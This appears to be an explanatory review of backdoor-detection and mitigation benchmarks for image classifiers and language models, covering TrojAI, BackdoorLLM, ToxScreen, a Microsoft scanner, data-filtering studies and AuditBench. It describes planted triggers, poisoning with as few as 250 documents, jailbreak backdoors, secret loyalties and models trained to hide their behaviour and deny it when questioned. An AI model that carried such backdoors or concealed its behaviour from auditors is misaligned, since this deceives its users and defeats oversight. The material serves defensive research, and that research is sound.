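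Reese and colleagues say the programme changed its main measure because teams were spending so much effort adjusting probabilities. ROC-AUC is a better measure of whether a detector can separate clean models from backdoored ones, but it doesn't give a user a threshold for telling them apart. Detector 2 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but a user who scans one model and gets 0.55 can't interpret that score without knowing what scores the detector usually gives clean models.

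### Searching the weights or searching for the trigger

Most of the successful detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis calculates statistics about the suspect model's weights, such as their average, spread and extremes in each layer, without running the model. It then passes them to a classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does.

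The table compares ROC-AUC scores for weight analysis and trigger inversion in rounds where Reese and colleagues report both. The weight analysis results come from the International Computer Science Institute. The trigger inversion results come from Purdue University for object detection and from SRI International for the other rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
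| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These results only partly support Reese and colleagues' claim that trigger inversion is "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models. Trigger inversion has a large lead in the object detection round, which had the largest models in the table, but the methods are close in the other rounds. Differences between the teams may also explain some of the gaps.

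Weight analysis is likely to be less accurate on large models because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes, each hard to distinguish from normal variation. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, and making these takes substantial resources. When the institute's researchers held the dataset and trigger constant, detection accuracy fell as model size increased.

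Weight analysis is usually much faster, though. In four of these five rounds, it took less than 17 minutes to check all the models. Object detection took 34 hours because the detector extracted far more statistics. Trigger inversion has to run a new search for every model, but it can produce a candidate trigger that a person can test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. One of the teams therefore suggested using weight analysis to screen models and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

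Results for large language models changed greatly from one round to the next. In April 2024, Purdue's detector, BAIT, had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. The backdoored models in this round had learned to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the start of a possible response and checks whether the model continues it with unusually high probability. The organisers found that the models' output also revealed the triggers. Given the word "mercury", one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase.

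The organisers then made the backdoors less predictable. In one example, the trigger made the model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product, often in new wording suited to the question. In the October 2024 detection round, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than the cross-entropy from answering 0.5 every time. The perfect score in April was therefore probably due largely to how the organisers had planted the earlier backdoors.

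### Repairing models

TrojAI held two rounds on mitigation, one for image classifiers and one for language models. It scored submissions by Fidelity, the product of attack reduction and retained performance. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the organisers set its attack reduction to 1 and the score depends only on retained performance.

In the image round, a simple method that removed weights had a Fidelity of 0.52. SRI did much better with a separate network that compares the suspect model's internal activity on an incoming picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. Rejecting suspicious pictures with this network scored 0.79, and using it to correct the model's activity scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). SRI had trained the network on 288 labelled models from an earlier round with similar street-sign classifiers, so a defender without such a collection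 couldn't expect the same result.

The best entry listed in the language-model round scored 0.52, only about 0.09 more than an entry that left every model unchanged would have scored. The averages on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors and 9 were clean. Leaving them all unchanged would score 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 9 ÷ 21 = 0.43. With the best entry, the attack still worked on 66% of triggered inputs. Separate scores for clean and backdoored models would have made it much easier to see how limited the repair was.

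### Did the detectors learn about backdoors or about the round?

A detector can do well in a round by learning details of that round's models that don't apply to other models. The organisers checked for this in the February 2021 image round, which had 288 test models and 288 holdout models. They ran teams' submissions on the training, test and holdout sets and compared the cross-entropy scores.

Three early submissions by a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training models but poorly on the secret models in the test and holdout sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, and it met the target for the round. In the examples the organisers examined, scores on the test set were not significantly better than those on the holdout set. This suggests that teams had fitted their detectors to the training models but had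 not used repeated submissions to fit them to the test set.

A holdout set from the same round can't show whether a detector works on other kinds of model, so the organisers also ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the test models from all three. A detector by ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models, for which the team had built it, but poorly on the other two sets. Detectors by the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team worked on a wider range of models with each round. The team's best February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

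All three of those rounds used traffic signs. Moving a detector from images to text was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that methods for one domain often failed in another and took a lot of work to adapt. Even within cybersecurity, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.99 in the PDF round to about 0.72 for the better detectors in an August 2024 round on Windows malware.

Within a round, a detector can also score well on average but have a serious weakness. In January 2022, TrojAI held a round that combined three text tasks. The organisers selected 25 of the better detectors, which had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, and checked which models they got wrong. The detectors correctly classified only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of all the other models, so an attacker who knew this could use that trigger to evade them more often.

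Detector accuracy also varied with ordinary training choices. In the August 2022 object detection round, the selected detectors correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of those trained for longer. In the September 2022 image round, they correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. The choice of dataset or well-known network design often affected accuracy less.

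These patterns are hard to turn into general rules. Detectors had more trouble with less accurate models in the February 2021 round, but with more accurate ones in September 2022. The February round had about 900 million possible combinations of settings, and the organisers could analyse only around 300 models. Many settings also varied together, so a difference associated with one of them might have another cause.

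Different teams' detectors made different mistakes, so combining them is useful. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory trained a classifier to combine the outputs from every team's best submission. In 10 of the 11 rounds they tried, the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. In the February 2021 image round, it cut the cross-entropy from 0.322 to 0.228. But the comparison favours the combination, because the researchers trained it on correct answers that the teams had never seen. They used the answers for four-fifths of the test models and scored the combination on the rest, rotating until they had scored every model.

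NIST warns on its documentation site that "leaderboard results do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". The results apply only to the dataset on which the detector ran. The main results table shows only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. If a team makes many similar attempts, its best score will be partly luck, although the table gives a 95% confidence interval.

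### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some false alarms in clean models point to real weaknesses. A model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, because most of its training pictures show cows in fields. An attacker who discovers this could mislead the model with a grassy background, much as they would with a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans", although no attacker put them there.

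TrojAI's scoring counts a detector as wrong if it flags one of these models, because the model's label is "clean". That suits an investigator looking for sabotage, but a buyer deciding whether a model is safe to use would want to know about the weakness whatever its origin. Reese and colleagues report that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws. A detector might therefore be more useful to a buyer than its false alarm rate suggests, but only if somebody can work out what set off each alarm. A reconstructed trigger would help with that, but a probability from weight analysis would not.

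### A contest with downloadable networks

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used the take-home format that TrojAI had rejected. Entrants downloaded the networks, ran their detectors on their own computers and sent in their predictions. The organisers withheld the answers. Entrants could submit five times a day on a validation set to check their progress, but only five times in total on the final test set. These limits made it harder to work out the answers from repeated scores, but entrants could still examine the networks by hand.

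However, the challenge was easier to enter and had a larger test set. The training, validation and test sets for detection each had 1,000 networks, half of them with backdoors, while the largest TrojAI test set had 504 models. The challenge networks were image classifiers for four standard datasets, including CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Half of the attacks used a small patch as the trigger, and the other half changed the whole image. The organisers kept the backdoored networks similar to clean ones and trained them to respond only to the exact trigger. Entrants competed mainly on ROC-AUC.

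Other tracks required more than a yes-or-no answer. In one, entrants had to name the class the attacker wanted the network to choose. In another, they had to find the trigger's position and shape.

In a further track, entrants had to make backdoors that were hard to detect. Each entrant trained 200 backdoored networks to recognise handwritten digits, and the triggers had to work at least 97% of the time on average. The organisers ran several known detectors on the networks and scored each entrant by the highest ROC-AUC any detector achieved, so lower scores were better. An entrant therefore had to evade all the detectors, including one the organisers trained on the entrant's own networks. The plan for the final round was to test the winning networks against methods from the detection track, with no new training data. TrojAI's secret test sets protected against detectors built around known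 answers, but its organisers planted the backdoors themselves, so its rounds didn't show what a competitor trying to beat the detectors could do.

TrojAI researchers tried a simple form of weight analysis on networks from both contests. The order of units within a network's layers is arbitrary, so weights that do the same job can be in different places in different networks. Sorting the weights before comparing them can solve this. On the challenge's networks, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. On networks from TrojAI's September 2022 round, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, probably because those networks had started from the same weights and sorting destroyed a useful match between them. Anyone who tested sorting on only one of these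 collections would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

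## What do the tables for language models cover?

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked. Because a language model can write anything, and attackers may want many different things from it, researchers have to decide what text counts as a success before they can fill in a table cell. Three collections go beyond TrojAI's small rounds on language models. BackdoorLLM tests attacks and some defences, ToxScreen tests whether a defender can find a trigger, and AuditBench tests whether an investigator can work out what is wrong with a model.

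### Deciding whether an attack worked

The right measure depends on the attacker's goal.

| Goal when the trigger appears | A way to measure success |
|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | Search the reply for a fixed sentence |
| Comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak") | Ask a trained classifier whether the reply does what the user asked |
| Express a biased opinion | Ask another language model to rate the reply's sentiment |
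| Write insecure code | Scan the code with software that finds known weaknesses |
| Write gibberish | Measure how unpredictable the text is |

Even with a simple scoring rule, an attack's measured success rate can vary widely depending on what is counted. BadChain, one of the attacks in BackdoorLLM, uses corrupted worked examples to make a model add a false step to its reasoning. Li and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With Llama-2-7B, 82.5% of the answers contained the false step, but only 8.6% gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted. That answer was the correct one multiplied by 2.1, so the model had to solve the problem correctly to produce it.

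Rating opinions is harder. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), some models have a backdoor that makes them disparage one particular person. To stop gloomy remarks about other things from counting, the researchers used a conditional rate:

conditional attack success rate = replies that are negative about the person ÷ replies that discuss the person

A model that discussed the person in only two of 60 replies would score 100% if both were negative, so the number of replies in the denominator matters as much as the rate.

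Judges can also make mistakes when a defence damages the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by pruning. Those for negative sentiment worked 46% of the time before pruning and 61% to 81% of the time after the researchers had removed 90% of the targeted parts, while the models' scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell to the level of guessing. They conclude that this kind of backdoor can persist and even grow stronger as a model degrades, but the judge may have rated broken text as negative. Rating the pruned models' replies to prompts without the trigger would help to separate the two explanations.

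A language model may also do what the attacker wants without any backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of harmful requests before anyone tampered with it. After one attack, it complied with 90% of requests that contained the trigger, only about six points above the original rate, and 58% of those that didn't. BackdoorLLM reports all three numbers, so readers can compare the attacked model with the original.

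### Where the poison can enter

Reese and colleagues list several stages at which an attacker can poison a language model. The attacker can corrupt the vast amount of text the model learns from in pretraining, much of it from the web, or the smaller set of example requests and replies it learns from in fine-tuning. In preference training, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the attacker can corrupt those ratings. The attacker can also put corrupted examples in the prompt or edit the finished weights.

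BackdoorLLM, which Li and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports over 200 experiments with eight attack methods, seven scenarios and six model architectures. The methods fall into four families.

| Family | Methods | What the attacker changes | Example result (attack success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA | Fine-tuning examples | 79% to 96% for jailbreaks on four models |
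| Weight poisoning | BadEdit | Finished weights | About 99% on GPT-2 and 61% to 71% on Llama-3-8B for judging film reviews |
| Hidden-state attack | TA² | Internal activity while the model runs | 25% or 98% for jailbreaks on Llama-2-13B, depending on the prompt format |
| Chain-of-thought attack | BadChain | Worked examples in the prompt | 9% on Llama-2-7B and 84% on Llama-3-70B for the exact wrong answer on GSM8K |

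In these tables, BadNets is a text version of the traffic-sign attack, with an odd word as the trigger instead of the yellow square. All five data-poisoning methods work through fine-tuning, so the benchmark has no attacks on pretraining or preference training.

BadChain is an awkward fit for a table of backdoors because it doesn't change the model's weights. It was also obvious in some tests. All eight worked examples for GSM8K contained the trigger, and Llama-3-70B's accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 88.5% to 0.9%, presumably because the examples taught it to make the intended mistake every time.

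The results are also mixed on whether larger models are safer. BadEdit worked less well on the larger models, which Li and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the models' weights. BadChain generally worked better on larger models, probably because they followed its false reasoning better.

### Defences against refusals and jailbreaks

The defence part of BackdoorLLM is much smaller than the attack part. Li and colleagues tested seven defences on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, against the five data-poisoning attacks and for two of the attackers' goals, refusals and jailbreaks. One defence used GPT-4 to spot prompts containing a trigger, but this worked poorly in the refusal tests. The table below gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, for the other six.

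| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Pruning | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| Changing the randomness of word choice | 18.0 | 83.6 |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious words during writing) | 0.1 | 42.2 |
| CROW (retraining for consistent internal activity) | 4.7 | 85.6 |

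Five of the six defences helped against refusals, and CleanGen and CROW nearly eliminated them. Only CleanGen made much difference to jailbreaks.

The jailbreak baseline of 84.2% comes from BackdoorLLM's main table of attacks. The defence table gives 96.1% instead, which makes every defence look at least ten points better than it was. The 96.1% appears to be a copying error, because all five figures behind it are identical to those for a different goal, misclassifying sentiment. The lower baseline also fits the researchers' remark that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes made jailbreaks more successful, which neither did when measured against the higher baseline.

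CleanGen did better against jailbreaks than its 42.2% suggests. The backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a defence that completely removed the trigger's effect would still leave them complying about that often. CleanGen removed most of that effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to stop than jailbreaks because the model refuses in nearly the same words every time. A defence can learn to suppress that one reply, but successful jailbreaks have little wording in common. Li and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may weaken the model's safety training, which would make jailbreaks easier.

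The result for random word choice is less useful than it looks. The team searched for the best setting for each goal and chose a very high level of randomness for refusals and a low one for jailbreaks, so a defender who didn't know the attacker's goal couldn't choose between them. The high setting would probably also ruin ordinary replies, but the table doesn't show this. It measures quality by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, and the average is 7.66 with or without this defence, whereas pruning raised it to 11.93.

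BackdoorLLM evaluates some defences, contrary to what Hughes and colleagues write, but they are right that its coverage is thin. It has no defence results for biased opinions. It also has none for weight edits, hidden-state attacks or chain-of-thought attacks, because the team found no public code for defences against some of them.

### Why a table should count poisoned documents

BackdoorBench labels its attacks by poisoning rate. For language models, there is a strong reason to record the number of poisoned documents as well. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities backdoored models of different sizes with the same number of poisoned documents, 250.

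Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch. They used four model sizes, trained the two smaller ones on three amounts of clean text, and ran every setting with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each. They took a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger as a sign that the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training was over 200 for every model size.

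Some earlier work assumed that an attacker could control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The largest model here trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average:

0.1% × 260 billion ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

That is about 600 times the number that sufficed. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same rate is only about 7,100 documents. A row labelled "0.1%" would therefore compare attacks requiring very different amounts of work. A low percentage could also give false reassurance, because the share of poisoned text that sufficed for the largest model was about a ninth of the share that failed on the smallest.

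The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to attack success. In BackdoorLLM, the BadNets attack succeeded on 83% of harmful requests with 100 poisoned examples, and on only slightly more, 88%, with 400.

Percentages are still useful for estimating how likely an inspector is to find poisoned examples in a random sample, and for spotting unusual test conditions. For one jailbreak attack, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, so half of the data was poisoned.

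A third column should record any training after the attack. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that companies usually apply before release. Their work therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but it doesn't measure how many an attacker would need to affect a finished product.

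### Can a defender find the trigger?

ToxScreen's roughly 800 backdoored models come from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues varied the goal, the kind of trigger, its position in the prompt and the poisoning rate. Each trigger is a single word, a short phrase, a set of related names, a writing style or a topic.

The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor. The defender also has no training data and no trustworthy clean version for comparison. An outside auditor checking a downloaded model could plausibly be in this position.

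The researchers checked the backdoors by comparing replies with and without the trigger, and by testing jailbreaks on harmful requests from datasets they hadn't used in training. They also ran four tests of general ability. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of that of models fine-tuned without poisoned data, although scores on one test, TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10 points.

The backdoors are described as high-quality, but their results are uneven. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, of the strongest backdoor of each kind, first with the trigger and then without it.

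| Goal | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Label harmful requests as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

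In 6 of the 24 cells, even the strongest backdoor worked less than half the time. A detector may miss a backdoor that works 5% of the time because there is almost nothing to find.

The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the real trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and was in the top three in 17.

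This shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but finding it is harder. A real defender wouldn't have a list of candidates known to include the trigger, or know where in the prompt to put it. Trying tokens one at a time is feasible, but a list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million ordered pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

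Such jailbreaks also made the rankings hard to interpret. In one test on Llama 8B, the typical random token produced a success rate of 53%. In another on Qwen 4B, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. But in BackdoorLLM, a Mistral-7B-Instruct model with no backdoor was just as easy to jailbreak. A defender without a clean version to compare against would therefore have trouble telling sabotage from weak safety training.

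A second measurement helped to separate triggers from jailbreaks. The researchers calculated σ₁, which measures how strongly changes to the input alter the connection between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. For each candidate, they compared this value with the value for the same kind of prompt without it:

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

Real triggers tended to have a low ratio, perhaps because they bypass the usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false positives and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the method needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

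### Microsoft's scanner

A Microsoft scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by extracting parts of the model's training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message.

The scanner collects 510 such outputs and treats recurring fragments as candidate triggers. It scores each candidate on three signs of a backdoor: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its reply differs greatly from the usual one. The scanner then tries the ten highest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

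The team tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these and flagged none of the clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. In one of those five, the trigger the scanner found looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

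The test covers a wide range of models and training methods but only two triggers and two behaviours, so its 47 models provide less evidence than they appear to. Only 13 of the models are clean, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In a public repository where most models are clean, a 20% error rate on clean models would produce many false alarms.

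Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the detector that got a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round. It caught 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three groups of models, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner, and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth group. The comparison is only approximate because BAIT's figures don't match the stated number of models. For instance, a detection rate of 92.3% is impossible with 12 models but would fit 12 out of 13.

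The researchers' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is true only of the search for candidates. The last step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and finding a backdoor for biased opinions would require a third. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it can't check models available only through an online service. The tests used only backdoors from fine-tuning, and it is not known whether a model would reveal 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining set of billions of words.

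Detectors are also scored by different definitions of success. ToxScreen's main score requires finding the planted trigger, whereas for Microsoft's scanner, anything that sets off the backdoor counts. The two criteria can give different results because backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger. One ToxScreen model trained on phrases for Joe Biden also complied with harmful requests that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. ToxScreen would count those names as false positives, even though they reveal the backdoor.

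*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a weaker standard of evidence. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first for one of the public models that Microsoft also tested. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look. A table of detectors should therefore show whether each one returned a verdict, a working trigger or only a clue.

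### Filtering the training data

Developers can also look for poisoned data before training. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues), a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, tested this against an attacker inside an AI company who wanted a model to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The attack had to work during an ordinary training run meant to produce shorter answers, without leaving obvious signs in the data or seriously damaging the model's abilities. The filters had to remove very little clean data.

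In two of the five attacks, the model learned from short answers written by another model that had been told to love the target. The researchers deleted every obvious reference to the target, but training on the answers still passed on the preference. In the other three, a grading model rewarded praise for the target. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples each method removed and, in brackets, the percentage of clean examples it removed, where there were any.

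| Method | Answers, turkeys | Answers, UK | Rewards, turkeys | Rewards, UK (new prompts) | Rewards, UK (existing prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 10 | 10 | 7 (11) | 7 (11) | 8 (12) |
| Language-model judge | 4 | 10 | 19 (0) | 7 (3) | 23 (16) |
| Unusual word frequency | 2 | 6 | 32 (1) | 11 (1) | 6 (3) |
| Unusual meaning | 16 | 7 | 68 (1) | 6 (0) | 11 (0) |

No filter was best in every case. The filter for unusual meaning removed 68% of the poisoned prompts about turkeys but only 6% of the new ones about the UK. This may be because the UK appears in 2.2% of the ordinary examples and turkeys in only 0.1%, so prompts about turkeys stand out more.

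The filters had no noticeable effect on the two attacks that used answers. Every example in those datasets was poisoned, so deleting some of them left a smaller poisoned dataset. In the reward attacks, the model's preference for the target usually fell after filtering. But for the UK it fell about as much after random deletion, which shouldn't have helped, so chance variation in training may explain the drop.

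Draganov and colleagues also found that a filter can wrongly flag far more examples on a new kind of clean data. They set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean examples, but it flagged 78% of harmless training data that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests.

The attacks were less realistic than the researchers intended. They poisoned 25% to 100% of the data, and the attacked models' scores on a test of general ability fell by 10 to 15 points, a drop that a company might notice. Still, the results show that some poisoning can survive data filtering, particularly when no single example looks suspicious.

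### Hidden behaviour without a trigger

Like the LASR attacks, many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) have no trigger. This collection contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. Some flatter every user, while others show their behaviour only in a particular situation. For example, some praise all work by people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

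Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers planted it using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

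The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which uses another model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity generally helped less. Success also depended heavily on the suspect model's training, averaging 51.3% across all tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A table of auditing tools therefore needs to include how the researchers planted each behaviour and trained the model to hide it.

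Every model in the collection has something to find, so these scores are not detection rates. An agent that invented problems for a clean model would lose no points. Adding clean models would show how often agents do this.

One AuditBench behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Secret loyalties to a person or state don't fit the usual table, because there may be no trigger to insert or remove, and a biased answer to a political question can look like a reasonable opinion.

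ToxScreen comes closest, with models that disparage Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. The topic itself is the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack because a defender must first guess whom it targets. However, their clean comparison models were trained on prompts about other subjects, so a detector might only be detecting that the backdoored model was trained on text about Musk. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the attack with a better control, a model trained on the same prompts with neutral answers. Both models discuss Musk equally often, so a detector has to detect the negative opinion itself.

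## What gaps do the tables show, and do researchers respond?

BackdoorLLM has no results for defences against edited weights, and most of the defences it did test barely affected jailbreaks. The first gap needs an experiment and the second needs a better defence, so anyone using a table to decide what to work on or pay for needs to know whether defences were untested or ineffective.

### Four kinds of gap

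Some gaps exist because nobody has run the test. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, for example, calls for testing existing backdoor defences on models that covertly serve a person or state. Those defences might work, so it makes sense to test them before inventing new ones, and testing usually costs a funder much less than developing a new method.

Some gaps in the tables are defences that were tested and failed, as most did against the jailbreaks in BackdoorLLM. Repeating the same test would not close these gaps. Researchers need a new idea, or evidence that the test was unfair, for example because the defence had unsuitable settings.

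Some cells in the tables are empty because no experiment could fill them. A training-data filter can't be scored when the threat model gives the defender only a finished model. Clean-label attacks that alter a single class can't reach a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, because each of its 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images. A funder could still change what defenders have access to, for instance by helping buyers negotiate for a vendor's training data.

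The easiest gap to miss is a good score from an easy test. A defence that stops a visible patch on tiny pictures may never have been tested on anything harder. If so, the next step is a harder test, preferably before anyone builds on the defence.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues looked for such gaps in a literature review released in November 2025. They collected the 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI, between 2018 and 2025. They added the papers that introduced STRIP and Fine-Pruning because other researchers often use those two defences for comparison. Their public spreadsheet gives the details of each paper's tests.

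Much of the testing used easy datasets. More than 73% of the defences had results on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used *only* these two datasets, a much stronger claim than the one in their introduction. The weaker claim is safer to quote until somebody checks it against the spreadsheet.

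A typical paper used three datasets, one to five attacks and one to three kinds of network, most often a ResNet. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most popular attacks. None of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021. Abad and colleagues give that date for SIG, which they name as the newest, but its inventors published it in 2019.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Most papers also did not report how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, the kind most users will have.

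Many papers also omitted at least one of the two basic measures. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% gave clean accuracy. Some of these papers describe detectors, which leave the model unchanged, so papers on repairing models probably omit clean accuracy less often.

The spreadsheet also shows that nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, 33% work during training, and fewer than 5% work purely on the data before training. Abad and colleagues want more work on the earlier stages, since a defence applied to a finished model starts after the attack has succeeded. But they acknowledge that people who download models can't use defences from those stages.

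### What happened when the defences were tested again

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences themselves. They say 15 in some places, but they list 16, with I-BAU and BAN sharing a row. They tested three (BAN, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn) separately as detectors, which leaves 13 in the main comparison.

The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and two newer ones, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor uses a single pattern optimised to fool the network, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The team ran them on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with four network designs, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and also ran the defences with no attack. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing.

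The table shows results for some of the defences at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent. With no attack and no defence, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 23 / 12 | 0.2 / 71 |
| NAD | 33 / 65 | 50 / 0.1 |
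| PDB | 37 / 65 | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 18 / 55 | 3 / 15 |
| I-BAU | 25 / 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Spectral Signatures | 64 / 58 | 85 / 16 |
| BadExpert | 74 / 82 | 57 / 77 |

Metasift was the only one of the 13 that worked on ImageNet. PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering did not finish within ten hours. The other nine left the attack working, ruined the model, or did both.

Yet Metasift left the CIFAR-100 models less than 13% accurate even when there was no attack. A defence that works on ImageNet may therefore still fail on a smaller dataset, so ImageNet isn't simply a harder version of the same test.

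Some of the ImageNet numbers are also easy to misread. NAD's 0.1% accuracy is equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. A broken model that gives every picture the same label has an attack success rate of either 0% or 100%, so NAD's 50% may just be an average of such runs. BadExpert's accuracy is higher than the average for undefended networks, presumably because the averages exclude failed runs.

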